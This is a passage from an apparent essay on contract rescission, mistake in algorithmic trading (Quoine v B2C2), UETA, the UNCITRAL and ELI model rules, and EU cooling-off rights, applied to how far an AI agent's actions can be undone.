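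These decisions came from the common-law courts, which required the claimant to return the original thing in its original condition. Until Parliament merged the two systems in the 1870s, England also had separate courts of equity, which offered more flexible remedies. As late as 1867, Lord Cranworth supported the strict rule in the House of Lords, saying in a Scottish appeal, *The Western Bank of Scotland v Addie*, that a claimant must be able to put the other side back "in the same situation" as before the contract.

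Eleven years later the House of Lords decided Erlanger v New Sombrero Phosphate. A syndicate had bought the lease of a phosphate island and sold it, at about twice the price, to a company it had set up. Members of the public bought shares in the company without knowing about the markup, and found out about eight months later. By then the company had started mining, so it could not return the island in its original condition. The court unwound the sale anyway. Lord Blackburn explained that equity could "take accounts of profits, and make allowance for deterioration". It could therefore grant rescission whenever the result would be "practically just", even without exact restoration.

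Salt v Stratstone applied this to an ordinary purchase. In 2007 a dealer sold Mr Salt a "brand new" Cadillac for £21,895, according to The In-House Lawyer's *The Court of Appeal clarifies the law on remedies for misrepresentation*. The law firm Gowling WLG adds that the car was two years old and had been in a collision. Salt tried to return it in 2008 because of defects, and learned its history only from documents the dealer disclosed during the lawsuit. The first judge awarded him about £3,000 in damages instead of his money back.

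The dealer argued that rescission could not restore the original position, because Salt had registered and driven a car that was unregistered when he bought it. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because registration had changed only the car's legal status and a payment could account for his use of it. CMS's *Court of Appeal clarifies when damages are recoverable in lieu of rescission* confirms that neither use nor lost value prevented rescission. A seller who wants a deduction for either has to prove the amount.

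When a court rescinds a contract, who bears a fall in value varies from case to case. Davies and Hare think that a seller who misled the buyer should bear it. In *Westville Shipping Co Ltd v Abram Steamship Co Ltd* (1923), the House of Lords allowed rescission of a shipbuilding contract although a slump in freight rates had reduced its value. But in *Cheese v Thomas* (1994), a case of undue influence, two relatives had paid towards a house that, Estates Gazette reported, had lost a third of its value by the time it was sold. The court set the transaction aside and divided the loss in proportion to their payments.

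Tamblyn complains that "practical justice" depends too much on the individual judge. That uncertainty also affects how to classify an agent's actions. Salt's purchase was legally reversible, but he waited eight years to learn on what terms. Since nobody could have capped the cost in advance, the purchase would count as hard to recover rather than compensable on Waghmare and Sufi's scale.

### A Jaguar sold three times

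The fourth bar protects an innocent third party who has acquired rights in the property. Whether it applies depends on the order of events, as *Car & Universal Finance Company Ltd v Caldwell* (1963) shows.

On the evening of 12 January 1960, a man named Norris bought John Caldwell's Jaguar with £10 in cash and a cheque for £965, and drove it away. At ten the next morning, Caldwell learned at the bank that the cheque was worthless. He went straight to the police and asked the Automobile Association to look for the car. The same day, Norris sold it to a dealer, Motobella, which knew that something was wrong with his title. On 15 January, Motobella sold it to a finance company that knew nothing of the fraud. If Caldwell's contract with Norris was still in force then, the finance company owned the car.

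A person who rescinds a contract must normally tell the other side. Lord Justice Upjohn noted that telling a third party or writing a private note is not enough. But Norris had hidden so that nobody could reach him, and the court refused to let him profit from that. It held that Caldwell had ended the contract on 13 January by doing everything he could to recover the car, so he owned it again two days before the finance company bought it. If Caldwell had waited until the 16th, the finance company would have kept the car because it had bought it honestly.

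One of two innocent parties had to bear the loss, and Lord Justice Sellers saw nothing unjust in placing it on the finance company, which had apparently never seen the car and had hired it out to a customer who may not have existed. He also suggested that Parliament should consider letting courts divide such losses.

Suppose someone agrees under duress to deliver ten machines, and the buyer resells the first four to an honest customer. On the traditional view, the resale could bar rescission and leave the victim bound to deliver the other six. Tamblyn argues that courts should first cancel the contract, which frees the victim from future deliveries, and only then decide what anyone can recover from past ones. He would treat delay and impossible restoration the same way. This separation is useful for agents, whatever its merits as law. Even if a user can't retrieve files an agent has shared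 or recover last month's subscription fee, they can still revoke the link and stop the next payment.

### Other legal systems

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011), an influential but unofficial summary of US law, allows rescission more widely than English law does. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Contracts (2d) Restitution When Other Party in Breach* notes that the remedy extends to a material breach, meaning a serious failure to perform. An American buyer may therefore be able to unwind a contract for such a breach, even if the supplier never misled or pressured her. An English buyer would normally terminate the contract and claim damages.

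German law lets people undo contracts for mistake more readily than English law does, but they may have to pay the other side. Under the German Civil Code, a person who misstates what she wants, such as by typing 100 instead of 10, can avoid the contract if she acts without undue delay after discovering the error. She must then compensate the other side for what it lost by relying on her words, up to what the contract would have been worth to it, unless it knew or should have known of the error. A person who was deceived has a year from discovering the deceit to avoid the contract and does not owe this compensation. If an agent mistypes an order, its user can therefore cancel promptly under the German rule but may owe an uncertain amount, whereas under the English rule she usually cannot cancel.

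### Acts that people can take back without a reason

Rescission applies to contracts, which bind both sides as soon as they agree. Some other legal acts take longer to become final, and until then the person who made them can revoke them without giving a reason.

| Act | Can the maker take it back? |
|---|---|
| An offer | Yes, if the withdrawal reaches the other person before they accept |
| A firm offer, which promises to stay open | In the US, a merchant's signed offer to buy or sell goods binds for the stated time, up to three months; in England, the promise usually binds only if someone paid for it or the maker used a deed |
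| A completed gift | No, unless there is a ground such as undue influence |
| A revocable trust | Yes, usually until the maker dies |
| A will | Yes, until the maker dies or loses mental capacity |

These rules fit poorly with Waghmare and Sufi's scale, where a change is harder to undo once an outsider has seen it. An heir who has read a will has no right to the money while the person who made the will is alive, and a supplier who has read an offer has no contract until it accepts. If the office agent emails an offer to buy chairs at the wrong price, the user can withdraw the offer with a second email if she does so before the supplier accepts. She can't undo the first email, so the supplier will still know what price she was prepared to offer.

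### Four questions about an agent's action

The bars translate into questions that someone can ask about a tool call, whether or not it makes a contract.

| Bar | Question | When the answer causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party rights | Has an outsider relied on it? | A client has booked flights for the meeting date that the agent sent |
| Impossible restoration | Can someone return the thing, or pay for the difference? | Staff have already handed out the misprinted brochures |
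| Lapse of time | Has the time for reversal passed? | The $400 ticket is in its 25th hour |
| Affirmation | Has the principal, the person the agent acts for, accepted the result? | The user noticed the wrong chairs and kept using them |

The question about reliance needs to cover more than the legal bar does. Under that bar, a court protects an outsider who paid for the property without knowing about the defect, but not one who received it as a gift. The client who booked flights acquired no property from the agent's user, but correcting the date will still cost him money.

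Caldwell's case also suggests how to ask that question before the agent acts: is the principal likely to notice a mistake before an outsider relies on it? Caldwell discovered the fraud the next morning, and the honest buyer appeared two days later. Crane also noticed the PocketOS deletion well before any renter arrived. If an agent sends an order to another firm's agent, which orders parts within seconds, the principal has almost no chance to notice a mistake first.

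Railway's 48-hour window starts at the deletion, even if nobody has noticed it, just as Leaf's five years started at the purchase. Judges have been moving away from that approach because it punishes people who had no reason to act. A software company has a better reason for a fixed period, since it can't store every deleted file forever, but the period protects only users who check their agents' work within it.

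Acceptance, by contrast, requires knowledge. The lorry buyer lost because he knew about the defects when he sent the lorry out again. A user who clicks "approve" on a summary that omits the mistake has not accepted the mistake in this sense, and a log entry of her click is weak evidence of acceptance. Acceptance is also the only one of the four that may not prevent reversal in practice, since a user who was content with an edit on Monday can still restore the old file on Tuesday.

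### Where the analogy fails

Rescission changes legal rights but may not restore the parties' practical positions. The Court of Appeal held that Caldwell had regained ownership of the Jaguar on 13 January 1960, but the ruling came in December 1963, after nearly four years of dispute over who could have the car. A court could also set aside a contract under which someone disclosed a trade secret, but the recipient would still know it.

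Conversely, the gallery could physically have taken back the painting of Salisbury Cathedral, but the buyer had no right to make it do so. A search for inverse actions, such as POLAR's, would find "return the picture, refund the price" but might not show that the refund depended on the gallery's consent.

Two of the office agent's four actions, editing a private file and emailing a confidential attachment, need not involve a contract, so there may be nothing to rescind. The $20,000 transfer may carry out a contract, but rescinding that contract would give the user a claim against the payee and would not automatically return the money. Separate rules apply to a payment sent by mistake.

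The largest difference is that rescission requires a ground. Courts look for a flaw in how the contract was made, usually something the other side said or did. Most agent errors involve no such fault. If the office agent misreads a calendar and buys the $400 ticket for the wrong day, the airline has not misled or threatened anyone. The buyer can cancel without a reason in the first 24 hours only because the airline or a statute allows it, and after that the law of rescission does not help her. She might be able to rescind if the seller knew about the mistake when it accepted the order, but that is hard to prove when the seller is also software.

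## Mistakes in contracts made by software

When people negotiate a contract, a court can ask what each of them knew when they agreed, but if software makes the deal for both sides, they may not know about it until afterwards. *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) reached Singapore's Court of Appeal after two programs traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The judges knew of no earlier case in which a court had dealt with this kind of mistake in algorithmic trading.

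### Thirteen trades overnight

Quoine ran an exchange on which customers traded cryptocurrencies. It was also the main market-maker, constantly posting offers to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. Its software based those offers on prices from other exchanges.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its trading software. The software could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped posting new offers to trade bitcoin for ether, another cryptocurrency. The setting that should have reported the failure was switched off. Over the next six days, customers used up the remaining offers.

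B2C2, a trading firm, also posted offers through software, most of it written by its director, Maxime Boonen. The program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Boonen had added a fallback price so that it could keep running when there were too few offers. The fallback was to sell one ether for 10 bitcoin, when the market rate was about 0.04.

Two other customers, Pulsar and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. On the night of 19 April the exchange's software calculated, from the few offers left, that their collateral might no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, and received about 3,093 bitcoin. Pulsar's account had held only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange didn't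 check whether an account held enough to pay for a trade.

At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked it to call urgently. Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the entries in the customers' accounts, and B2C2 sued.

### Why the reversal was a breach

Quoine could reverse the trades easily because it kept the accounts on both sides. But its own terms provided that once the exchange had filled an order, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine argued that this applied only to customers, but the court found no such limit in the wording. The court also refused to read in an unwritten right to reverse abnormal trades, since that would contradict the written term.

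Four weeks before the trades, Quoine had warned in a risk statement on its website that it might cancel transactions made at an "aberrant value". The court held that the statement never became part of the contract, because Quoine had not told customers that it was changing the terms. The statement would not have helped Quoine anyway, because it covered system failures that produced a price the customer had not intended, and both programs had worked as designed.

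Quoine's remaining argument was mistake. Under Singapore law, one side's mistake about a fundamental term makes a contract void if the other side actually knew of the mistake, and voidable if the other side should have known and also behaved unconscionably. Both tests depend on what B2C2 knew or should have known, and nobody there knew about the trades until the morning.

The court looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew, because B2C2's program was deterministic. The same input always produced the same output, so the program's behavior could be traced to his choices. The judges would consider his knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were formed, so a firm that discovers a counterparty's mistake and leaves its program running to profit from it can't rely on having been unaware of it when the program was written. The test was whether the programmer knew, or should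 have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

Boonen passed this test. He had chosen the fallback mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in an extreme market, and he thought trades at that price unlikely. The court added that someone who had planned to exploit such a mistake would not have reacted with an urgent email like his.

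The majority also held that the customers' mistake, wrongly assuming that the exchange would work properly, was about the circumstances and not about a term. The judges compared this with an English case, Statoil v Louis Dreyfus (2008), in which an employee settled a claim using the wrong date for a ship's unloading. The other side noticed and said nothing, but the settlement was still binding because the date was not one of its terms.

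That distinction rules out relief for many ordinary agent errors. If the office agent misreads a calendar and buys a ticket for the wrong day, it gets the ticket it ordered. On this reasoning, the sale would probably stand even if the airline knew about the misreading. The user has a better argument if the agent orders 100 chairs when its instructions say 10, because quantity is a term of the contract, but the user still has to prove what the seller knew.

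Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim, although B2C2 failed to show that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust. The trial judge had already refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much that such an order would cause substantial hardship. B2C2 was left with a claim for damages, which the court would assess at a later hearing.

### The case for undoing the trades

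Jonathan Mance, the one dissenting judge, agreed that Quoine's terms gave it no right to cancel, but he would have allowed the reversal because of the mistake. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and using them should not commit people to results that anyone would recognize as a malfunction.

Mance thought the majority's test was almost impossible to meet, because Quoine would have had to show either that Boonen foresaw these particular trades or that no trade at his fallback price could ever have an innocent explanation. Mance would instead ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, a question B2C2 had answered in its email at 6:15.

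Mance would have made the contracts voidable rather than void, to protect any honest third party who had bought the bitcoin in the meantime. There could have been such buyers, since B2C2's software had sold the equivalent of nearly a third of that bitcoin on nine other exchanges before the reversal. Nobody argued that those sales prevented Quoine from undoing the trades. Mance also gave little weight to Quoine's carelessness, because a mouse eating through a cable could have caused the same failure.

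The majority considered it artificial to imagine people reviewing trades that both sides had chosen to leave to software. The parties could have bargained for a right to review or cancel trades but had not. A court that supplied one afterwards would be letting them reconsider the price.

This is a fair objection to a general power to correct bad bargains, but Mance's test is narrower. It is easy to apply to a price 250 times the market rate and would rarely help someone who overpaid by 20%. The majority's rule leaves a larger gap. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two academics whom the court quoted, warned that testing for knowledge at the time of contracting would make automated traders immune from this kind of claim, and that a programmer could not realistically be expected to know of a future mistake. The court replied that the programmer need only foresee the type of mistake. The rule therefore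 covers a program designed to exploit other people's errors, but not a firm that profits by luck and then refuses to return the money.

### When nobody chose the price

The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". The appeal judges also tied their rule to deterministic programs. That rule fits an AI agent built on a language model badly, mainly because no person chooses the model's output in the way Boonen chose 10 bitcoin. This is true even if a developer runs the model so that the same input gives the same output.

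It is also unclear who counts as the programmer. One company may have trained the model, another built the agent, and a user given it the instructions. Suppose a seller tells its agent to accept the best offers for some used equipment. A buyer's agent mistakenly offers $4,000 for a printer instead of $400, and the seller's agent accepts. None of the people on the seller's side expected this or planned to profit from it, so under the majority's test the sale would probably stand.

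The result would be harder to defend if the seller's agent had written in its log, before accepting, that the offer looked like a typing error. Boonen's program could not recognize a mistake, so it made sense to look only at what people knew, but an agent may be able to recognize one. A court could treat the log as evidence of what the seller knew, much as it can attribute an employee's knowledge to an employer, though *Quoine* does not settle whether it should.

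Mance's test is easier to adapt because a court can apply it without finding a programmer. The court needs only to know the facts of the transaction and judge how a reasonable trader would see them.

### A right to correct errors

US law has a more specific remedy, which depends on whether a person had a chance to correct the error. It appears in section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Act. A person can avoid the effect of a mistaken order if all of the following are true:

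1. She made the error while dealing with another party's "electronic agent", which can be as simple as an automated shop website.
2. That system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
3. On learning of the error, she promptly notifies the other party and explains that she did not intend to be bound.
4. She takes reasonable steps to return what she received, or to destroy it if the other party asks her to.
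5. She has not used it or received any benefit or value from it.

Suppose a shopper who wants 10 chairs types 100 by mistake, on a page that places the order as soon as she presses Enter. She can cancel if she acts promptly and leaves the chairs in their boxes. If the site first shows "100 chairs, $40,000" with a button to edit the order, she loses this right because she had a chance to correct the mistake, even if she didn't read the page. The requirement to leave the purchase unused is difficult to meet for information, because someone who has read a report has probably received its value.

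The duty to notify starts only when the buyer learns of the error. A seller cannot remove the right in its terms, as Maine's version, *Effect of change or error*, makes clear. If the conditions are not met, the ordinary law of mistake and the parties' contract apply.

The right to undo a mistake does not clearly cover errors that occur when a buyer orders through her own agent. The version in the New Jersey Statutes covers a mistake that a person makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. A shopper who correctly asks for 10 chairs has made no mistake if her agent orders 100. If she mistypes the number, the mistake is hers, but she made it while dealing with her own agent rather than the seller's.

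The buyer's best argument is that the agent is a tool, like a keyboard, so if the law treats its order as hers, it should treat its error as hers too. The seller can reply that the section protects people who face a system they can't control, whereas she chose her agent and could have limited what it bought, and the wording favors the seller. Even if a court accepted her argument, she would lose if her agent had clicked through a confirmation page on the site. Her position is stronger if the seller supplies the agent, since she is then dealing with another party's agent.

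Companies can't use this right, because it belongs only to individuals, but another part of the section may help them. Under West Virginia's version, *Effect of change or error*, the parties can agree on a security procedure for detecting errors. If only one side follows it, that side can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. Two firms might agree that the supplier's system must query any order more than five times the usual size. If it doesn't, a buyer whose agent followed the procedure has an argument for cancelling, provided a court accepts that the agent's wrong quantity is the kind of transmission error the section covers.

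### An optional rule for unexpected actions

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) separates the question of whose action it was from whether the other side can rely on it.

Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected, so a user can't escape a contract just by saying that the agent made it. Factors in identifying that person include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

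Article 8 deals with reliance. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side cannot rely on an automated action if both of these conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it

The rule covers deterministic programs as well as AI systems, and outside interference as well as faulty code. It does not require misconduct by the other party. The article is optional because some drafters thought existing contract law was enough and a separate rule might interfere with it. The drafters also considered a rule for determining a person's state of mind when software acts for them, but left this to judges.

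Article 8 might not have helped Quoine. Pulsar could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, so the first condition is met. The second would depend on whether a reasonable firm in B2C2's position should have known this while its staff were asleep. B2C2 could also argue that the irreversibility clause was an agreement to the contrary.

The second condition is the main barrier for everyday errors. An airline that sells a ticket for Tuesday has no reason to suspect that the buyer wanted Wednesday. An agent could reduce this problem by disclosing its limits. If each order includes a note that the agent may not spend more than $2,000 without approval, a supplier that accepts a $9,000 order will find it hard to claim it had no reason to suspect a mistake.

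### Consumers and their digital assistants

According to the law firm Freshfields, the Data Act is the only EU law that specifically addresses automated contracting, and it does so only in a very narrow context. The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit, has proposed a fuller set of rules for consumers. Its members adopted 25 articles in April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025).

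*Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law*, a 2023 presentation by Twigg-Flesner, one of the project's leaders, again starts by treating an assistant's actions as the consumer's. It balances this with powers for the consumer to set the assistant's parameters, object to or halt contracts, and disconnect the assistant.

The Institute's summary of its *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains that Article 6 of the final rules helps consumers prevent unwanted contracts. It requires suppliers of assistants to build in a confirmation or an objection model, or to let consumers opt out entirely. A consumer who misses the assistant's message buys nothing if it has to wait for her confirmation, but she may end up with an unwanted purchase if it proceeds unless she objects.

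When prevention fails, Article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer if they deviate from reasonable expectations, as they might after a malfunction. A court that rescinds a contract releases the consumer from something she agreed to, whereas under Article 22 she can argue that the agreement was never hers. Either way, somebody still has to return any goods and money that have changed hands.

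At the webinar, law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether this was fair to traders who deal with an unpredictable assistant. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission praised the project for contributing to legal certainty but cautioned that some obligations might be rigid enough to discourage innovation.

Businesses could settle the question by contract before any legislature does. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the Institute has not yet approved, offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome" and lets the parties choose one. Their choice can decide who pays if, for example, a contract lets a customer's agent order up to $10,000 of furniture, the customer privately sets a limit of $2,000, and the agent orders $9,000 of chairs.

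| An outcome is unexpected if it | Is the $9,000 order unexpected? |
|---|---|
| Falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | No, it is under $10,000 |
| Was not reasonable for the parties to expect | Probably not, unless the customer's past orders were much smaller |
| Deviates from the parameters the user set in accordance with the contract | Yes, if the contract allowed the customer to set a lower limit |

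The third definition protects the customer best, but it makes the supplier bear a risk it cannot see. The first is easier for both sides to check.

### Who should bear the mistake

The case for holding users to their agents' contracts is that sellers rely on those contracts. A seller sees an order but not the instructions behind it, and may ship goods or turn away other buyers within minutes. The user chose the agent, benefits from its speed and can set its limits. Making these contracts easy to escape would also invite abuse. A buyer whose purchase has fallen in value could blame the agent, much as the builders in the Sindall case cited a sewer when they tried to rescind.

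The argument against this is that it protects sellers who have not relied on anything. B2C2 noticed the problem within hours, and keeping the trades would have given it a windfall rather than spared it a loss. Consumers are also badly placed to prevent agent errors, because they can't inspect the model or test it on thousands of purchases, while the company that supplies the agent can do both.

These positions are fairly close, since both limit when a contract can be undone. Mance would not have undone trades if that harmed honest third parties, and section 10 denies relief to a buyer who has used the goods. They differ mainly over a seller who had no reason to suspect an error and has already spent money on the order. The stronger case is for holding the user to the contract, because the seller could not have avoided the loss. The user may then have a claim against the agent's supplier.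 UNCITRAL's model law leaves that question open, and the European Law Institute's rules address it in detail. If the mistake was obvious and the seller can still return the money at little cost, there is little reliance to protect.

### Building the correction step

Under *Quoine*, it is safest to correct a mistake before the contract forms. Boonen could have programmed B2C2's software to stop trading when it had too few prices to read, and Quoine could have checked that its customers owned the bitcoin it was selling for them. An office agent can check the quantity, price and date against the user's instructions before it submits an order. If the seller's terms make completed orders final, the agent should treat the purchase as hard to reverse, even if the website has a working "cancel" button.

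Section 10 gives sellers a reason to provide a confirmation step that agents can use, because doing so removes a ground for cancellation. For an agent that shops through software rather than a web page, the seller's system could return a summary of the order and require a second call to accept it. If the buyer's agent accepts the order automatically, the buyer may legally have had an opportunity to correct an error even though she had no practical chance to do so. The agent should stop if the summary differs from what she asked for, and show her the summary if her original request was ambiguous.

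Under rules based on reasonable expectations, a user who wants to show that an order was unexpected needs a record of the instructions and limits in force when the agent placed it. A log written afterwards by the same agent is weaker evidence than a record made at the time.

Once someone discovers a mistake, the agent should notify the seller and stop using what it bought. Other automated processes have to stop using it too, since a second agent might otherwise unpack, resell or build on the purchase before the first finishes reporting the error.

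## Cooling-off periods and what they exclude

Rescission requires a ground, but consumer law gives some buyers a fixed period in which they can cancel without a reason. When an agent orders the wrong size shoes from a shop that did nothing wrong, cancelling within that period is often the only legal way to undo the purchase.

The term "cooling-off period" covers both withdrawal rights, which let a buyer cancel a contract that already binds both sides, and waiting periods, which delay when an act takes effect. In France, for example, a borrower cannot accept a mortgage offer until ten days after receiving it, and in California a gun buyer has to wait ten days to collect the gun.

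EU mortgage law requires each country to give borrowers at least seven days to think, through a waiting period before the contract, a right to withdraw after it, or a combination of the two. A waiting period delays every borrower, including those who are already sure, while a withdrawal right avoids this delay but requires both sides to return what they received whenever a borrower uses it. Agent builders face the same trade-off when they choose between holding an action before it runs and letting the user undo it afterward.

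For flights booked at least a week before departure, a US Department of Transportation rule requires airlines either to hold the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or to let the customer cancel within 24 hours without penalty. A person who books slowly might never notice which option the airline chose, but the choice matters for an agent that pays at once, because an airline that offers the free hold does not also have to refund the ticket.

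### Trigger, length, notice, cost and waiver

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from a purchase made at a distance, including online, or away from the trader's business premises, such as on a doorstep. Only people buying for purposes outside their work count as consumers, so a company whose AI agent orders the wrong chairs does not have this right.

Suppose a consumer's agent orders a desk chair for €300 on 1 March and it arrives on the 10th. Her 14-day withdrawal period runs from delivery, so she can withdraw until the end of the 24th. For services and downloads, the period runs from the day the contract is made. Once she tells the seller she is withdrawing, she has another 14 days to send the chair back. The seller must refund the €300 and the standard delivery charge within 14 days of hearing from her, though it can hold the refund until it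 receives the chair or proof of posting. She pays the return postage unless the seller agreed to pay it or failed to warn her about it. She may try the chair as she would in a showroom. If she works in it for a week, she can still withdraw, but she owes the seller for the value it has lost.

The cooling-off period starts at delivery even if nobody has opened the box, so someone who lets an agent shop for her has to check what arrives. If the seller never tells her about the right to withdraw, she gets up to 12 more months to use it and owes nothing for any value the goods have lost.

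The EU's Court of Justice applied the notice rules strictly in DC v HJ (2023). A firm had rewired a man's house without telling him that he could withdraw from the contract. He withdrew after the firm had finished the work, and the court held that he owed nothing. The firm could not get its labor back, but the court made it bear the loss because traders would otherwise have little reason to send the notice.

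The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, has a rule on door-to-door sales, while the US Truth in Lending Act gives borrowers a right to rescind certain loans secured on their homes. Congress called this right "rescission", but the borrower needs no legal ground to use it.

| | EU distance and doorstep sales | FTC rule on door-to-door sales | US loans secured on a home |
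|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Most consumer purchases | Sales of at least $25 at the buyer's home, or $130 at a temporary location such as a hotel room | Most loans secured on the borrower's main home, except the loan that buys it |
| When time starts | Delivery of goods; otherwise the contract | The sale | The latest of signing, the notice and the required cost disclosures |
| Length | 14 days | Until midnight on the third business day | Until midnight on the third business day |
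| If the notice is missing | Up to 12 more months | The seller has committed an unfair or deceptive practice | Up to three years, or until the borrower sells the home |
| Who pays | The buyer pays return postage and for any use beyond testing | The seller collects the goods or pays for shipping | The lender refunds its fees and gives up its claim on the home, then the borrower returns the money |
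| Waiver | None | Only in an emergency, in the buyer's own handwriting | Only in a financial emergency, in the borrower's own signed statement |

The home-loan rule combines both designs. The lender cannot pay out the money until the three days are over, so a borrower who cancels in time has no loan to repay. If the lender forgot to give the notice, the borrower may still cancel two years later, but if she has spent the money on a new roof, she has to find the same amount elsewhere. A developer could copy this rule by letting an agent sign a contract at once but holding the payment until the cancellation period ends, if the seller agrees.

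The waiver rules predate AI agents by decades but suit them well. Lenders may not use printed waiver forms, and a door-to-door buyer has to describe her emergency by hand. Both requirements give some assurance that a person thought about giving up the right. A ticked box would give very little assurance, since an agent may tick it just to get the order through.

### The withdrawal button

To help buyers find out how to use their right to withdraw, a 2023 EU directive added Article 11a, which requires an online withdrawal function, to the Consumer Rights Directive. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* gives 19 December 2025 as the deadline for putting the directive into national law, and traders have had to comply since 19 June 2026.

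A consumer who bought through a website or app can now press a control labeled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear. She gives her name and identifies the contract, then presses a second control to confirm. The trader must send an acknowledgement that records the date and time. The control must stay available for the whole withdrawal period. She can still withdraw by letter or email.

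Other proposals have borrowed the idea. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (Busch, Fletcher and Ledger, 2026) suggests a "privacy button" for opting out of personalized advertising. ECC-Net, the network of European Consumer Centres, wants people to be able to end any online subscription in two or three clicks.

### Thirteen exceptions

Article 16 of the directive lists thirteen kinds of contract without a right to withdraw. In nine of them, the trader usually could not return to its original position after a withdrawal.

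| No withdrawal from | What the trader could not get back |
|---|---|
| A service, once the trader has fully performed it | The work |
| Goods made to the buyer's specifications or clearly personalized | The materials, since few other people want curtains cut for her windows |
| Goods that spoil or expire quickly | Anything another customer could still use |
| Sealed goods unsuitable for return on health or hygiene grounds, once unsealed | Goods it could safely resell |
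| Goods that mix inseparably with others after delivery | The heating oil, which is now in a half-full tank |
| Sealed recordings or software, once unsealed | Control of the copy, since the buyer may have made another |
| Single newspapers and magazines | A reader for yesterday's issue |
| Hotel rooms, car rental, catering, goods transport and leisure services for a set date or period | The date, if nobody else books it |
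| Digital content supplied online, once supply has begun | The buyer's copy, or what she has already read or watched |

For paid services and digital content, the exception applies only if the consumer expressly agreed to an early start and acknowledged that she would lose the right.

These nine entries are in effect a legally binding classification of what can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi's labels predict whether someone could repair an action, whereas Article 16 also determines who bears the loss if nobody can. The reasoning is much like the butcher comparison in Clarke v Dickson, although English courts later allowed money to make up the difference. The directive also allows this for ordinary wear, as with the chair, but it removes the right to withdraw altogether in the listed cases. This can be harsh in an individual case, but both sides can usually tell at the checkout whether the right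 applies.

The Court of Justice preferred that certainty in Möbel Kraft (2020), where a buyer ordered a fitted kitchen at a trade fair and withdrew before the seller had begun to make it. The court held that the exception for custom-made goods still applied, because a buyer's right should not depend on how quickly the seller starts work. An order for such goods is therefore final as soon as it is placed, even when cancelling would cost the seller very little.

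The hygiene exception is narrow. In slewo (2019), a man removed the protective film from a mattress he had bought online and then wanted to return it. The court held that he could withdraw because the seller could clean the mattress and restore it to a saleable condition, as a trader can with clothes that people try on and return. The return is therefore compensable, even though the film has been permanently removed.

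The exception for dated bookings is the crudest on the list. According to the directive's preamble, it exists because a trader such as a hotel sets aside capacity that it may find difficult to fill if the consumer cancels. The exception applies however early the consumer cancels, although that reason is persuasive the day before arrival and much weaker when an agent books a room nine months ahead and tries to cancel ten minutes later. Passenger transport is mostly outside the directive, so a European consumer whose agent books the wrong flight has to rely on the airline's own terms.

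### Four exceptions with other reasons

The trader could often take the goods back in the remaining four cases, and the exceptions rest on something else.

One exception covers goods and services whose price depends on financial markets outside the trader's control. A gold coin can be returned undamaged, but a buyer with a right to withdraw could wait 14 days, keep the coin if gold had risen and return it if gold had fallen. The exception prevents her from speculating without risk at the dealer's expense. Another exception covers wine that a buyer orders at a fixed price long before delivery and whose value depends on the market. The Court of Appeal had a similar concern about the builders in the Sindall case.

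Another exception covers urgent repairs for which the consumer asked the trader to visit. Someone who calls a plumber about a burst pipe has not faced a surprise sales pitch and needs the work to start immediately. If the plumber also sells her a new boiler during the visit, she can still withdraw from that sale.

The last exclusion is for public auctions. The other bidders leave once a sale ends, so if the winner withdrew, the seller would lose the price another bidder might have paid. The exclusion covers only auctions that consumers can attend in person. If an agent wins a lamp from a professional seller on an ordinary auction website, the consumer can normally return it.

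Anyone who turns Article 16 into labels for an agent should treat these four separately. Market-priced goods are especially awkward to hold, because the price may move while the user decides.

The other nine differ in when the right disappears. An agent that orders perishable or custom-made goods, or books a hotel for a fixed date, has no withdrawal right from the start, so any check has to come before the order. For boxed software, the right lasts until someone breaks the seal, and for a downloaded film, until supply begins with the consumer's consent. An agent that accepts immediate supply may therefore give up 14 days of protection for a film its user doesn't plan to watch until Saturday. It could instead complete the order and ask her before starting the download. In-app purchases raise the same issue many times a day, and *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the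 European consumer organisation BEUC, asks lawmakers to clarify that the right of withdrawal applies to them.

### Why the right exists, and who pays for it

The directive's preamble justifies the right to withdraw differently for each kind of sale. An online buyer cannot see the goods before ordering, and a doorstep buyer may face surprise or psychological pressure. Supporters also argue that people buy things on impulse that they would reject a day later. That argument depends on how people behave once they have time to reconsider, and many never use the right.

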